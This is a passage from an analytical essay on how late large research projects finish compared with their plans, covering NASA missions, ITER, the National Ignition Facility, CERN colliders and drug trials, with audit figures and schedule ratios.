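| Commercial Crew, Boeing | August 2017 | none | Fall 2026, expected | About 9 years late |
| IMAP solar wind probe | December 2025 | none | September 2025, launched | 3 months early |
| Roman Space Telescope | October 2026 | May 2027 | August 2026, launched | 2 months early |

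The early projects beat their original dates by a few months, while the late ones missed theirs by roughly three years or more. Delays can also differ widely between projects with the same goal. NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, with target dates four months apart. By March 2026 SpaceX had flown 12 crewed missions for the agency. Boeing's capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks on its crewed test flight in 2024 and returned without its crew. Boeing must now fly a cargo mission before the certification review, and in July 2026 NASA was still reviewing the launch date for that mission. A forecast for either company that used the other's record as its reference class would have been badly wrong.

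The Solar Electric Propulsion project, which is developing thrusters for deep space, has a bottleneck that faster design work cannot shorten. It must run a thruster long enough to show that the thruster will not wear out. The plan called for 23,000 hours, or about 31 months without a pause. Maintenance of the test chamber normally leaves the thruster running only 70 percent of the time, which stretches the test to nearly four years. As of early 2026, the team could not start the test before August, only 29 months ahead of the project's January 2029 date. NASA then reduced the project's goal by assigning the thrusters to a different spacecraft that needs fewer operating hours. Because of that change, officials said in June that they expected to meet the date.

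### What rebaselining does to the record

NASA sets a new baseline for a project when the development cost exceeds the existing baseline by 30 percent or more, or when a senior official decides that other events justify it. This can happen shortly before the project's original deadline, or after it. NASA approved a new baseline for the NISAR satellite in August 2022, one month before the original launch date, and one for the Low Boom aircraft in January 2024, two years after its first flight was originally due.

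By the dates in GAO's report, four NASA projects missed or are on course to miss their replacement dates, which should be easier to meet than the original ones because much of the work is done and the problems are known. Orion had 33 months from August 2021, when NASA approved its new baseline, to its new launch date and took 56, a schedule ratio of 1.7. NISAR took 35 months instead of 26, a ratio of 1.35. The Low Boom aircraft had nine months left and took 21, a ratio of 2.3. Solar Electric Propulsion is on course for 1.04 because of its shorter test. The sample is small, and it is unfavorable because NASA rebaselines only troubled projects.

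Rebaselining distorts GAO's totals less, because the auditors keep measuring from the original baseline. By that measure, the 18 projects in development had accumulated 14 years of delay, an average of about nine months each. The average is low partly because 12 of the 18 showed no delay, and none of those 12 had finished. NASA had canceled two of them and paused two more. One of the paused projects, the Gateway lunar station, would probably have missed its date by more than six months.

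Four of the 18 projects (IMAP, NISAR, the Low Boom aircraft and Orion) had completed development by July 2026. Their average delay was 2.3 years, three times the average for all 18. Including Roman, which launched a month after the report came out, lowers the average for completed projects to 1.8 years. A new project starts with no delay and can build it up only as its planned date approaches, so the average delay of projects still under way mostly reflects how recently they began.

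For the same reason, changes in the total are a poor guide to whether NASA is improving. The total rose by 11 months between the 2025 and 2026 reports. The combined delay of the projects that remained fell by one month, but two projects that had run ahead of schedule left the group, and their 12 months no longer offset delays elsewhere. In the next report, Orion, NISAR and the Low Boom aircraft will leave, removing 9.5 of the 14 years of delay, so the record will look much better even if no current project speeds up.

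Cancellation is less common at this stage than in the curriculum projects that Kahneman's colleague recalled. GAO lists 52 major projects from its annual reports since 2009 that have reached the end of development. NASA canceled three of them, and two more launched but failed to reach orbit. Including the canceled projects would hardly change a median delay. Counting the projects that NASA had halted by 2026 but that are not on this list would raise the share canceled. One of them, the effort to bring rock samples back from Mars, ended before it had a schedule baseline.

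### The Roman and Webb telescopes

The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope is the clearest recent case of a large research project that finished early. But its official schedule omits the years of early planning, because NASA sets a baseline only after a preliminary design review, when the technology is supposed to be ready. The project grew out of the 2010 survey in which US astronomers set their priorities for the decade, and the telescope launched 16 years later.

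NASA first committed to a launch by October 2026 and a total cost of $3.93 billion. In June 2021 it moved the date to May 2027 and raised the cost to $4.32 billion because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The team kept working toward an earlier date, and by 2026 it was aiming for August of that year, two months before the original commitment.

Several problems in the last year of work could have upset that schedule. In August 2025 the team put the telescope, instruments and spacecraft in a chamber that reproduces the cold and vacuum of space. One of the main instrument's 18 detectors could not send its data, and engineers got around the fault by reprogramming the electronics. When a lapse in federal funding closed much of the government later that year, Roman was exempt and testing continued. The administration had proposed ending the project, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Nancy Grace Roman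 Space Telescope Lifts Off to Open New Insights* (2026), but Congress kept paying for it. The team finished testing in April 2026, shipped the telescope to Florida in June and launched it on August 30.

Roman launched nine months before its 2021 commitment date and two months before its original one. The work was planned to take 71 months from June 2021 and took 62, a schedule ratio of 0.87. NASA had described Roman as under budget, but SpacePolicyOnline reported that by launch the agency was calling it "on budget". That referred to the 2021 budget, which was about 10 percent above the original.

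Unlike Roman, the Webb infrared telescope ran late. In 2010 its launch was planned for 2014, about four years away, but it took about 11 years, roughly 2.8 times as long. Its final cost was 450 percent over budget, according to strategy+business. In 2018, before the last stages of integration and testing, GAO responded to technical problems by recommending that NASA recalculate the project's odds of meeting its cost and schedule targets.

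Both are flagship NASA telescopes, so a narrow class of "large NASA observatories" would contain one early finish and one very long delay, which is too few cases to say which is normal. Roman's early finish does not prove that NASA has solved its problem with delays, especially since Orion finished three years late in the same year.

### Reserves or better methods

A NASA project can finish early simply because its public schedule contains extra reserve. Each major project has two schedules. The project manager works to the tighter one, called the management agreement, which already includes some reserve. NASA headquarters then adds more reserve to set the public commitment, called the agency baseline commitment, against which auditors measure delay. A project that meets its internal date will therefore appear early by the amount headquarters added. An early finish matters more for forecasts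 if a better method caused it, because such a gain could be large and could happen again.

The gap between internal and committed dates can make a project that finishes on schedule look early. NASA expects delivery of the spacecraft that will bring down the International Space Station in August 2028 but has committed to October, so delivery in August would count as two months early. The gap can also hide a delay. The builder of a new launch tower for NASA's Moon rocket had been working toward delivery in November 2026. By February 2026, NASA expected delivery four to eight months later than that, too late for the tower's intended mission unless special measures were taken. The tower would still have counted as early, because the baseline date was September 2027. Under the original 2019 contract, the builder should have completed the final evaluations by February 2023. NASA halted work on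 the tower before it was delivered, so none of these comparisons is final.

The IMAP probe launched three months before its commitment, most likely because it had unused reserves. NASA had budgeted development money through December 2025 and moved the unused $22.2 million to the probe's operations. GAO does not attribute the early launch to any new technique, and unused reserve would produce a gain of about three months.

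The seven months that NASA added to Roman's schedule in 2021 acted like reserve. If the pandemic delayed the project less than NASA feared, a launch well before May 2027 required no unusual speed. The added months cannot explain the whole result, because the telescope also beat the date set before the replan by two months. Reserve within the original schedule could explain those two months, as could the additional $382 million and the exemption that kept testing going in 2025. GAO does not say how much each contributed. It describes no change of method, and the work it reports in Roman's final year was ordinary assembly, testing and repair.

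A project can finish early by no more than the reserve time its planners set aside. The early launches of IMAP and Roman are therefore evidence that a large program can meet a cautious date when funding is steady and there are few late surprises, but they do not suggest that one could finish in half its planned time.

A larger reserve doesn't guarantee an early finish either. Two of the studies in the 2010 review found no correlation between a mission's planned cost reserve and its cost growth. Several members of the committee had seen managers create a reserve on paper by cutting the basic estimate below what the work would cost, so that the total stayed the same. The National Research Council concluded that reserves help only if they are added to a realistic estimate. The finding concerns money, but a manager can create spare months in a schedule the same way, by cutting the time planned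 for the tasks around them.

### Research facilities on the ground

The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, builds telescopes, ships and polar stations. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2026) found that four of the foundation's seven major projects under construction had slipped by 4 to 27 months since GAO's June 2024 report. The schedule for a fifth had moved up by a month. That project and one of the four late ones are upgrades to detectors at the Large Hadron Collider.

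These changes between two recent schedules are large for so short a period, and they leave out any delay that had built up before 2024. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, slipped ten months. A program to build research ships slipped 27 months in the 13 months between the earlier report and the new schedule of July 2025. Because the ships' expected finish moved back by more than the time that had passed, the latest date, April 2029, is weak evidence of when they will be ready.

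All of the projects stayed within their authorized costs, but the agency cut the scope of two of the seven. In Antarctica it cut the number of planned new buildings from six to one, partly because of scheduling and design problems. When the budget is fixed and the work goes badly, managers can delay the work or reduce its scope, and in this portfolio they did both. As with the shortened Edinburgh tram line, the completion date for the reduced work will understate how far the original plan fell behind schedule.

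The Office of Science at the US Department of Energy, which builds particle accelerators, light sources and other instruments, has the best audited record. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2008) examined 27 projects that the office completed in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, and found that 21 finished on time and 24 within budget. GAO counted a project as on time if it overran its original schedule by less than 10 percent. A five-year project could therefore finish five months late and still count as on time, whereas NASA's totals would include all five months. Even with that allowance, 78 percent on time is far better than anything in Flyvbjerg's data or NASA's recent record.

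The mix of projects partly explains this. Some of the 27 were heating and air conditioning improvements that cost a few million dollars, and others were scientific machines that cost up to more than a billion. The audit's summary results do not separate the two, so they cannot show how often the difficult projects finished on time.

Management probably helped as well. Department rules required one or two independent reviews over a project's life, but the Office of Science held as many as 17, with panels of up to 30 experts from other laboratories. Officials credited these reviews with catching overoptimistic estimates and technical problems early. The officials were well informed but had a stake in the matter, and nobody compared these projects with similar ones that had fewer reviews. The reviewers did bring experience of how earlier projects had gone, which Kahneman and Tversky found missing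 from most planning.

The office also kept projects on schedule by removing parts of them. To stay within its budget, the team building the Spallation Neutron Source, a facility in Tennessee that studies materials with beams of neutrons, acquired 5 scientific instruments instead of the 10 in its baseline. The department's inspector general and the office disagreed about whether this compromised the project's goals, and GAO could not tell because the goals were so broadly worded. A project with goals that vague can be counted as finished on time even if it delivers less than planned.

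GAO expected six of the 15 projects still under way in February 2008, or 40 percent, to finish late, compared with 22 percent of the projects already completed. If it was right, 71 percent of all 42 projects finished on time. GAO warned that interrupted funding and many retirements could make it harder to meet completion dates. The office had also yet to build most of the large facilities in its 20-year plan of 2003, including its share of ITER, an international fusion reactor.

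## Fusion experiments and particle colliders

Auditors usually count a project as finished once engineers have built or launched it. Fusion experiments and particle colliders have a second deadline, because their sponsors also promise a result from the machine. Some machines open years late but produce the result quickly, while others take more than a decade after opening.

### ITER's successive baselines

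ITER is a fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. Some of the nuclei fuse and release energy. The main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds (ITER, 2024). The project's schedules have used two main milestones. First plasma is when the machine first holds a plasma. Deuterium-tritium operation begins when the operators switch to the mixture of two forms of hydrogen needed to reach the power goal.

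When the partners signed their agreement in November 2006, Johnston (2006) reported in *ITER fusion reactor gets final approval* that construction should be complete by 2015. The timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives 2016 as the early date for first plasma, while World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives 2018 as the original date. Measuring from 2018 therefore leaves out two years of delay. By June 2009 the main experiments had slipped to 2026, five years later than recent timelines, according to Scientific American's *ITER fusion project faces more delays*. The ITER Council, which represents the member governments, approved the first full baseline a year later.

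| Date of plan | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years from plan to deuterium-tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 2018 | 2026 | 17 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | 17 |
| November 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| June 2024 | Replaced by research operation, 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

The values in the last column hardly fall, because the date for deuterium-tritium operation moved back by 12 years in the 14 years between the 2010 and 2024 baselines. A start in mid-2039 would give a schedule ratio of 1.7, measured from ITER (2010), which announced the first of these baselines.

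ITER's first plasma date also slipped between baselines. In June 2016, FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date* described December 2025 as five years later than the old schedule. It was six years later than the 2010 baseline, so the date had already slipped by a year without a new baseline.

The size of ITER's latest delay depends on the milestone. Full magnetic energy has slipped three years, from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation has slipped four years, from 2035 to 2039, a ratio of 1.2 against the 2016 baseline. Comparing first plasma, which was due in 2025, with the start of research operation, now due in 2034, gives a delay of nine years and a ratio of 1.9, but those two events are very different. The 2016 plan called for a brief hydrogen test at 100 kiloamperes, less than 1 percent of the full plasma current, after which workers would have resumed assembling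 the machine in four more stages. ITER now says that this test would have had little scientific value. Under the 2024 plan, workers install more of the machine before operation begins, and 27 months of research follow.

Four years is the better measure of the delay for anyone who cares about fusion power, since that goal requires deuterium and tritium. But 2025 was the date ITER had advertised, and governments had planned around it. The change also removed an early test: the 2016 plan would have produced a weak plasma in the machine a decade before the main experiments, leaving years for repairs if something failed.

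### Defects and the change of wall

Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) notes that the toroidal field coils, the D-shaped magnets around the chamber, were long considered ITER's most difficult component. The magnets use superconducting niobium-tin wire. According to ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, the world produced about 15 tonnes of this wire a year before ITER, and the project needed almost 700 tonnes, which would have taken 47 years at the old rate. Nine suppliers raised production to as much as 100 tonnes a year and delivered the wire in about eight years. Barabaschi has reason to stress ITER's successes, but the figures show a real gain in speed on a job whose output can be counted. The faster wire production did not bring the reactor's opening forward,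 because other parts were late.

Two of those parts, the vacuum vessel and the thermal shield, were much less exotic. The vacuum vessel is the steel chamber around the plasma. It comes in nine wedge-shaped sectors that workers must weld together, and the edges of some sectors did not have the specified shape. The thermal shield protects the cold magnets from heat, and its cooling pipes had cracked because chloride had corroded the metal under stress. Workers had lowered the first complete module into the reactor pit in May 2022. ITER identified the problems in late 2022, about two and a half years after assembly began, and announced in January 2023 that it would remove installed sectors.

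To repair the faulty edges, welders added metal and machinists cut the edges back to shape with portable milling machines built for the purpose. Other workers replaced the pipes with ones made of a more resistant steel and removed the coating from the shield panels. Module installation resumed in April 2025, 35 months after the first lift. That interval is a rough measure of how long the defects delayed assembly, though the team also used the time to check its documents and revise its procedures.

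The defects cannot explain why ITER missed 2025, because ITER acknowledges that it had told its members and the public since October 2020, two years before it identified the defects, that the date was out of reach. It blames factory closures during the pandemic, components that proved harder to make than expected, quality problems and overoptimistic planning for manufacturing and assembly. Becoulet (2025), in *The ITER project progress*, adds problems with the nuclear regulator and lists "unrealistic plans" as a cause. None of these accounts gives the number of months each cause added. After October 2020, ITER worked for almost four years without an achievable official schedule before it proposed the new one.

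In the same revision, ITER changed the material of the first wall, the surface that faces the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. It chose tungsten because it is more relevant to future commercial reactors, not to save time, so the rule for when a switch saves more time than it takes does not apply. Manufacturers had already completed several full-scale prototype panels in beryllium and now have to make and test tungsten ones. Engineers also had to redesign every type of panel. More than half of the blocks that support the panels already existed, so engineers are adjusting the panels' thickness to fit them.

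ITER has not given a separate delay for the new wall, which mainly changes the order of the work. For the first research phase, the machine will have a temporary tungsten wall without water cooling, so a burst of stray electrons cannot cause a water leak. Engineers can then install the permanent wall later, before deuterium-tritium operation. This keeps the permanent wall, a difficult component, from delaying the 2034 start, but engineers must still design, test and manufacture it in the meantime to meet the 2039 date. Tungsten melts at a much higher temperature than beryllium and may permit a simpler design, which could recover some of the time.

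ITER also raised the planned power of one heating system from 20 to 60 megawatts, added cold tests of some magnets, and allowed more time for commissioning. Some of the four-year delay therefore comes from extra work that should make later failures less likely.

### Running ahead of the 2024 plan

Since the new baseline, ITER has reported that its work is roughly on schedule. Project managers measure progress with a schedule performance index, the value of the work completed divided by the value of the work planned by the same date. Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, put the index at 0.99 for 2024, and Barabaschi put it at 1.0 throughout 2024 and 2025. ITER (2025) announced that the index had exceeded 1.0 in both years, meaning that the project was somewhat ahead. The three figures differ very little, so ITER was probably doing the planned work at about the planned rate.

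Module installation has gone better than that. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers placed the sixth of nine modules in late July 2026, almost six months early, in a 30-hour operation. They placed the seventh in November in 24 hours. 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on ITER's announcement, said assembly was six months ahead of the 2024 baseline, with the last two modules due by mid-2027. Since June 2024, the installers have therefore taken 29 months to do work planned to take about 35, a ratio of actual to planned time of 0.83.

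This is evidence that the 2024 plan was realistic about lifting modules, and that the crews learned from repetition. The modules are also on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finish date, so the project could finish six months ahead of that plan. But the lead did not grow between July and November. The crews still have to weld the nine sectors into a ring, and the National Research Council's review of space missions found that most delay arises after engineers begin assembling and testing the parts. ITER must also commission the whole machine, which nobody has done at this scale. The machine has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamaks.

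ITER was also on schedule at the start of its previous baseline. ITER (2016) reported that the project had met all 19 of its milestones for the year on time and on budget, and called this a positive sign for the new schedule. ITER (2018), published when that baseline was 19 months old, said first plasma in 2025 was still on track. When the baseline was 47 months old, ITER was telling its members that the date was impossible. The current evidence is better, since progress is harder to misjudge from modules in the pit than from a list of milestones chosen for the year, but the 2024 baseline was only 29 months old in November 2026 and had not yet lasted longer than the one that failed.

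The performance index will become less useful as the project goes on. At completion, the value of the work done equals the value of the work planned, so the index returns to 1.0 however late the project is. The index also resets with each new baseline, so ITER can be ahead of its 2024 plan while 12 years behind its 2010 plan.

Some of the time saved may come from something other than faster work. ITER (2026) announced that the French nuclear regulator had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from legislation on pressure equipment. The Council expected the exemption to save time and money. If a project finishes early because of an exemption like this, its finish date is weak evidence of how quickly another project could assemble a reactor.

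### Two schedules for the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses a different approach to fusion. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small gold cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays heat a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium inside the cylinder. The capsule's outer layer blows off, and the recoil drives the rest inward until the nuclei fuse. The US government built the laser mainly to study nuclear weapons without test explosions. The program defined ignition as a reaction that releases at least as much fusion energy as the laser delivers.

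The building and the ignition experiments had separate deadlines. The dates below come from two GAO reports, *National Ignition Facility* (2000) and *Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The ratios use the actual dates, March 2009 for the building and December 2022 for ignition. They count the first plan from mid-1995 and treat each deadline as the end of the year named, which falls in September for US fiscal years.

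| Date of plan | Building due | Schedule ratio | Ignition due | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Fiscal 2002 | 1.9 | 2003 | 3.2 |
| March 1997 | Fiscal 2004 | 1.6 | — | — |
| June 2000 | Fiscal 2008 | 1.1 | 2010 | 2.1 |
| June 2005 | — | — | Fiscal 2011 | 2.8 |
| August 2008 | — | — | Fiscal 2012 | 3.5 |

The building was finished about four and a half years late by the 1997 plan, often rounded to five, and six and a half years late by the original plan. Each new estimate of its completion date was more accurate than the last, as one would expect when the remaining work is visible and shrinking. The estimates for ignition didn't improve similarly. The program adopted the last one when the laser was almost complete and the deadline was four years away, and that estimate had the largest error relative to the time remaining.

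GAO blamed the construction delays on poor management by the laboratory and weak oversight by the Department of Energy. The original budget had too little contingency, and managers had not planned properly for the difficult work of assembling and installing 192 beams. The former head of the laser programs assured the department that the project was on schedule while receiving briefings on its growing problems. There were no effective independent reviews. The contrast with projects at the department's Office of Science, which held frequent reviews, is consistent with the idea that such reviews help, although the laser was also harder to build than most of those projects.

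The March 2009 completion date makes the project look somewhat more punctual than it was. Its managers had moved about $50 million of safety work out of construction and into the later experimental program, including concrete doors to contain radiation and equipment for handling tritium. The building met the completion criteria that the government had revised in 2000, but nobody could attempt ignition in it without that equipment. In December 2009 the laboratory stopped experiments for an expected four months, largely to install it, so the work delayed the experiments instead of the completion date. The optics also could not yet withstand repeated shots at 1.8 megajoules, the laser's design energy.

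The ignition program's goal also grew. Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010) noted that the 2008 plan added repeated, reliable ignition to the original aim of achieving it once. Officials replied that this work had always been due to follow and that they had only moved it into the same program. The change doesn't affect the ratios in the table, which are based on the first success.

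### How ignition came ten years late

In 2010 the program had reason to be confident. The scientists knew that plasma inside the gold cylinder could scatter the laser light, wasting energy or heating the capsule unevenly. They had redesigned the cylinder, and in tests at 1.2 megajoules they lost 6 percent of the energy, well within their limit of 15 percent. They planned to attempt ignition that year at 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules, keeping the laser's full energy in reserve.

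Outside experts were less hopeful. In 2005, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported that ignition by 2010 was possible but unlikely, and it reached the same view in 2009. Nobody had tested on this laser how the capsule's surface would behave under ignition-like conditions. Small bumps on the surface can grow into fingers that push into the fuel and cool the fuel. Scientists had simulated this in two and three dimensions, but GAO warned that simulations alone could not predict the result of an ignition attempt. Other experts worried that 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules would leave too little margin for losses.

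The fiscal 2012 deadline passed without ignition. On December 5, 2022, a shot delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to the target and released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5. The laser energy was 14 percent above the facility's original design and roughly 60 percent above the level planned for the first attempt.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the success to several changes:

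- **Modeling.** In 2018 the laboratory received a supercomputer called Sierra, on which its scientists ran the first high-resolution simulations of a whole spherical capsule in three dimensions. These clarified what had been preventing ignition and indicated that the program needed a better target.
- **Targets.** Designers made the capsule thicker, so that it would stay more stable as it collapsed, and changed the size of the gold cylinder. The manufacturers also learned to make capsules with fewer flaws.
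- **Laser pulses.** A thicker capsule needed a more energetic pulse, with the energy precisely balanced across all 192 beams. A three-year upgrade of the system that shapes the pulses ended in 2022. The laser's final optics already had two debris shields, one of them disposable. In 2021 technicians began adding a third between them, to protect the more valuable shield from fragments of the disposable one. It cut the number of damaged spots on the valuable shield by 98 percent and helped make shots above 2 megajoules practical.

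All of these came after the 2012 deadline, most of them for clear reasons. Sierra did not exist until 2018. The laboratory uses data from its experiments to correct its simulation codes, and it could not collect data from this laser until the laser worked. The redesign then needed more energy, which required better protection for the optics. Because the steps partly depended on one another, the program could not have completed them all quickly by adding staff in 2010.

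The laboratory doesn't say how much each change contributed, and an account written after a success tends to make every earlier improvement look necessary. The designers' prediction before the December shot is a better guide to what they knew at the time. Even with the new target, the new simulations and 13 years of experiments, they put the chance of releasing as much energy as the laser delivered at only slightly better than 50 percent.

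The program changed its method partway through, and the new method succeeded, but the program did not finish early because the method in the original plan had failed. The changes may well have brought ignition forward by many years, but no one can calculate how many, since nobody knows whether the original method would ever have worked. Progress was faster after the first success. A shot in July 2023 released 3.88 megajoules with the same laser energy, and two more in October released 2.4 and 3.4 megajoules, so results still varied a great deal from one shot to the next.

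### The Large Hadron Collider and its upgrade

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, decided in 1996 to build the Large Hadron Collider in a single stage and start it in 2005. The machine collides protons that travel in opposite directions around a 27-kilometer ring. The first beams circulated in September 2008. Nine days later, during a test, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. The liquid helium that cools the magnets escaped with enough force to damage dozens of magnets. Repairs took more than a year, and the first collisions came in November 2009, which gives a schedule ratio of about 1.4. CERN then ran the collider at about half its design energy for the first few years as a precaution.

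The Large Hadron Collider was about three years late if it counts as finished when beams circulated in September 2008. Counting it as finished only when collisions began adds another 14 months. As at ITER, the longest single stoppage was caused by a problem with an ordinary connection rather than with the most advanced part of the machine.

CERN is now rebuilding the collider to produce many more collisions, under the name High-Luminosity LHC. The work requires a long shutdown, which CERN has postponed twice. CERN's *LS3 schedule change* announced in early 2022 that the shutdown would begin in 2026 instead of 2025 and last three years instead of two and a half, ending in early 2029. Lamont's *Updated schedule for CERN's accelerators* announced in 2024 that the shutdown would begin another seven and a half months later and include about four months of extra work. The upgraded machine should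 now start in June 2030. Together the two changes have delayed its start by roughly two and a half years.

The later start was mainly due to the detectors, the instruments that record the collisions. The teams upgrading the two largest, ATLAS and CMS, had used up most of the spare time in their schedules, partly because of the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For the accelerator, contractors must drill 28 vertical shafts to connect new underground galleries to the tunnel. Planners first allowed six months for this, then cut it to two in 2021 to improve the schedule. After talking to specialists and potential contractors, they had to restore the six months.

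CERN switched the collider off on June 29, 2026, according to Nikhef's *CERN bids farewell to the LHC and enters Long Shutdown 3* (2026), so the shutdown began on the date set in 2024. This is weak evidence about whether CERN will meet the June 2030 date, because turning a machine off on schedule is much easier than rebuilding it on schedule. The shutdown's late start disrupted physicists' work less than a similar delay to a new facility would have, since the old collider kept producing data while they waited. ITER's physicists have no earlier machine of comparable size to use in the meantime.

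### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, a larger American rival to the Large Hadron Collider, never opened. President Reagan approved it in 1987, and construction began in Texas on a ring 87 kilometers around. Its planned collision energy was almost three times the Large Hadron Collider's design energy. The project's estimated cost more than doubled. Congress canceled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug roughly 23 kilometers of tunnel.

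A forecaster in 1996 who compared CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider only with colliders that had opened would have left out the most recent project of similar ambition, the Superconducting Super Collider, which the US Congress cancelled in 1993. Including it would have shown that such a project could be cancelled, though one case is not enough to estimate how likely that was.

One of the main aims of the canceled Texas collider was to find the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the process that gives other particles mass. Physicists found it at CERN in 2012. A forecast of when the Texas collider would open would therefore have failed completely, but a forecast of when the Higgs would be discovered could still have been right if it had allowed for another laboratory finding it first.

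### Delay in building and delay in reaching a result

Two of these programs have both opened a machine and reached the main result they promised. They opened similarly late, but then took very different lengths of time to reach the result. The Large Hadron Collider opened about four years late, and its physicists announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, less than three years after the first collisions. The National Ignition Facility opened four and a half to six and a half years late, depending on the baseline, and then took almost 14 years to achieve ignition, although the 2000 plan had allowed about two.

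Part of the reason is what the physicists knew beforehand. Theorists had worked out how often a Higgs boson of any given mass should appear and what traces it should leave. Once the collider worked, the search was largely a matter of recording enough collisions, and physicists could measure their progress by counting them. The particle's existence was still in doubt, but enough data would have settled the question either way. At Livermore, the physicists still had to discover which target would work, and firing more shots at the original one might never have produced ignition. The number of shots they had completed therefore couldn't show how close they were.

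Other searches at CERN resemble Livermore's problem more closely. Physicists there have discovered more than 85 hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, but their searches for fundamentally new kinds of particle have so far only narrowed the possibilities.

If the Livermore laser had opened earlier, the program would probably have succeeded earlier too, but by a smaller margin. Had the laser been ready in 2002, its scientists would have had more than six extra years of experiments and might have recognized the problems with the target much sooner. They would still have lacked a computer like Sierra and optics that could withstand shots above 2 megajoules, unless early failures had led the government to pay for both sooner.

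ITER's 2039 date is likewise for the start of deuterium-tritium operation, not for producing 500 megawatts of fusion power. Tokamak physicists can extrapolate from decades of measurements on smaller machines, so they may be in a better position than Livermore's scientists were in 2009, but they have never run a tokamak of this size. A forecast for the power goal needs one allowance for finishing the reactor late and another for the experiments that follow. At Livermore, the experiments delayed the goal more than late construction did.

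## Drug development

Drug companies, like the scientists at Livermore, can complete all their planned work without getting the result they wanted. About 14 of every 15 candidate drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

### From candidate to approval

Development starts with discovery, in which researchers choose a biological target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and search for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best molecules in cells and animals, then test one in people in three phases of trials. Finally, a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve the drug.

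*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculated the success rates below from 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023, counting a drug separately for each disease. The sizes and lengths of the three phases come from the FDA, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Main question | Participants | Length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
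| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | About 8 to 12 months | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four rates gives an overall chance of 6.7 percent. The same database gave 10.4 percent in 2014 and 7.9 percent in 2021. The chance also varies widely by disease, from 19.1 percent for blood disorders to 4.5 percent for respiratory diseases, so all drugs together are a poor reference class for any one drug.

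The trials take longer than the table suggests. Even at the top of the FDA's ranges, the three phases and the review add up to less than eight years. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells health data, gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. Companies often run several trials within a phase and lose time between them. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), by the IQVIA Institute, reports that those gaps grew by three months in 2025. Discovery and animal tests add more time, and *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for the whole process at more than 13 years.

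### What "late" means when most drugs fail

Of 100 candidates that enter phase I, about 47 reach phase II, 13 reach phase III and 7 win approval. The other 93 have no finish date and therefore no schedule ratio. Unlike the canceled space missions, they are too numerous to leave out of the average and mention only in a note. A company that says its drug will reach patients in 2032 usually means it will if every trial succeeds, which happens for fewer than one in ten drugs now in phase I.

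A drug can also fail even when its trial finishes on time. Novartis expected del-desiran, a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy, to succeed, and its chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year. In 2026 a late-stage trial missed its goal, and the company lost $30 billion in market value, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success*.

Stopping work on a drug early is often good management. Chancellor found that phase I success fell from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to under 40 percent in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for signs of effectiveness in phase I and drop weak drugs before the expensive trials. Each dropped drug counts as a failure, but dropping it early saves the company years of work.

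It makes more sense to forecast when some drug for a disease will be approved than when a particular drug will be, because several companies can try at once. If each candidate has a 6.7 percent chance of approval and their outcomes are independent, ten candidates give an even chance of at least one approval, and 34 give a 90 percent chance. In practice the outcomes are linked, because candidates for the same disease often share a target, and those that do will all fail if the target is wrong.

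### Planned and actual trial dates

It is easier to judge whether a single trial is on time, because its sponsor sets a target number of patients and a date for enrolling them. Sponsors enter both in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry, and revise them during the trial. The registry shows the latest version first, so a late trial can appear to be on time unless someone checks the original entry.

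Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment*, wrote a program to check whether 2,542 randomized trials in surgical patients, registered between 2010 and 2014, had finished on time. By October 2021, 20.4 percent had finished within their planned time, 49.6 percent had finished late, 21.5 percent had stopped, and 8.5 percent were still running past their planned end. The late finishers took a median of 12.2 months, or 66.7 percent, longer than planned. Companies finished on time no more often than universities and hospitals, but their late trials overran by less, a median of 48.8 percent.

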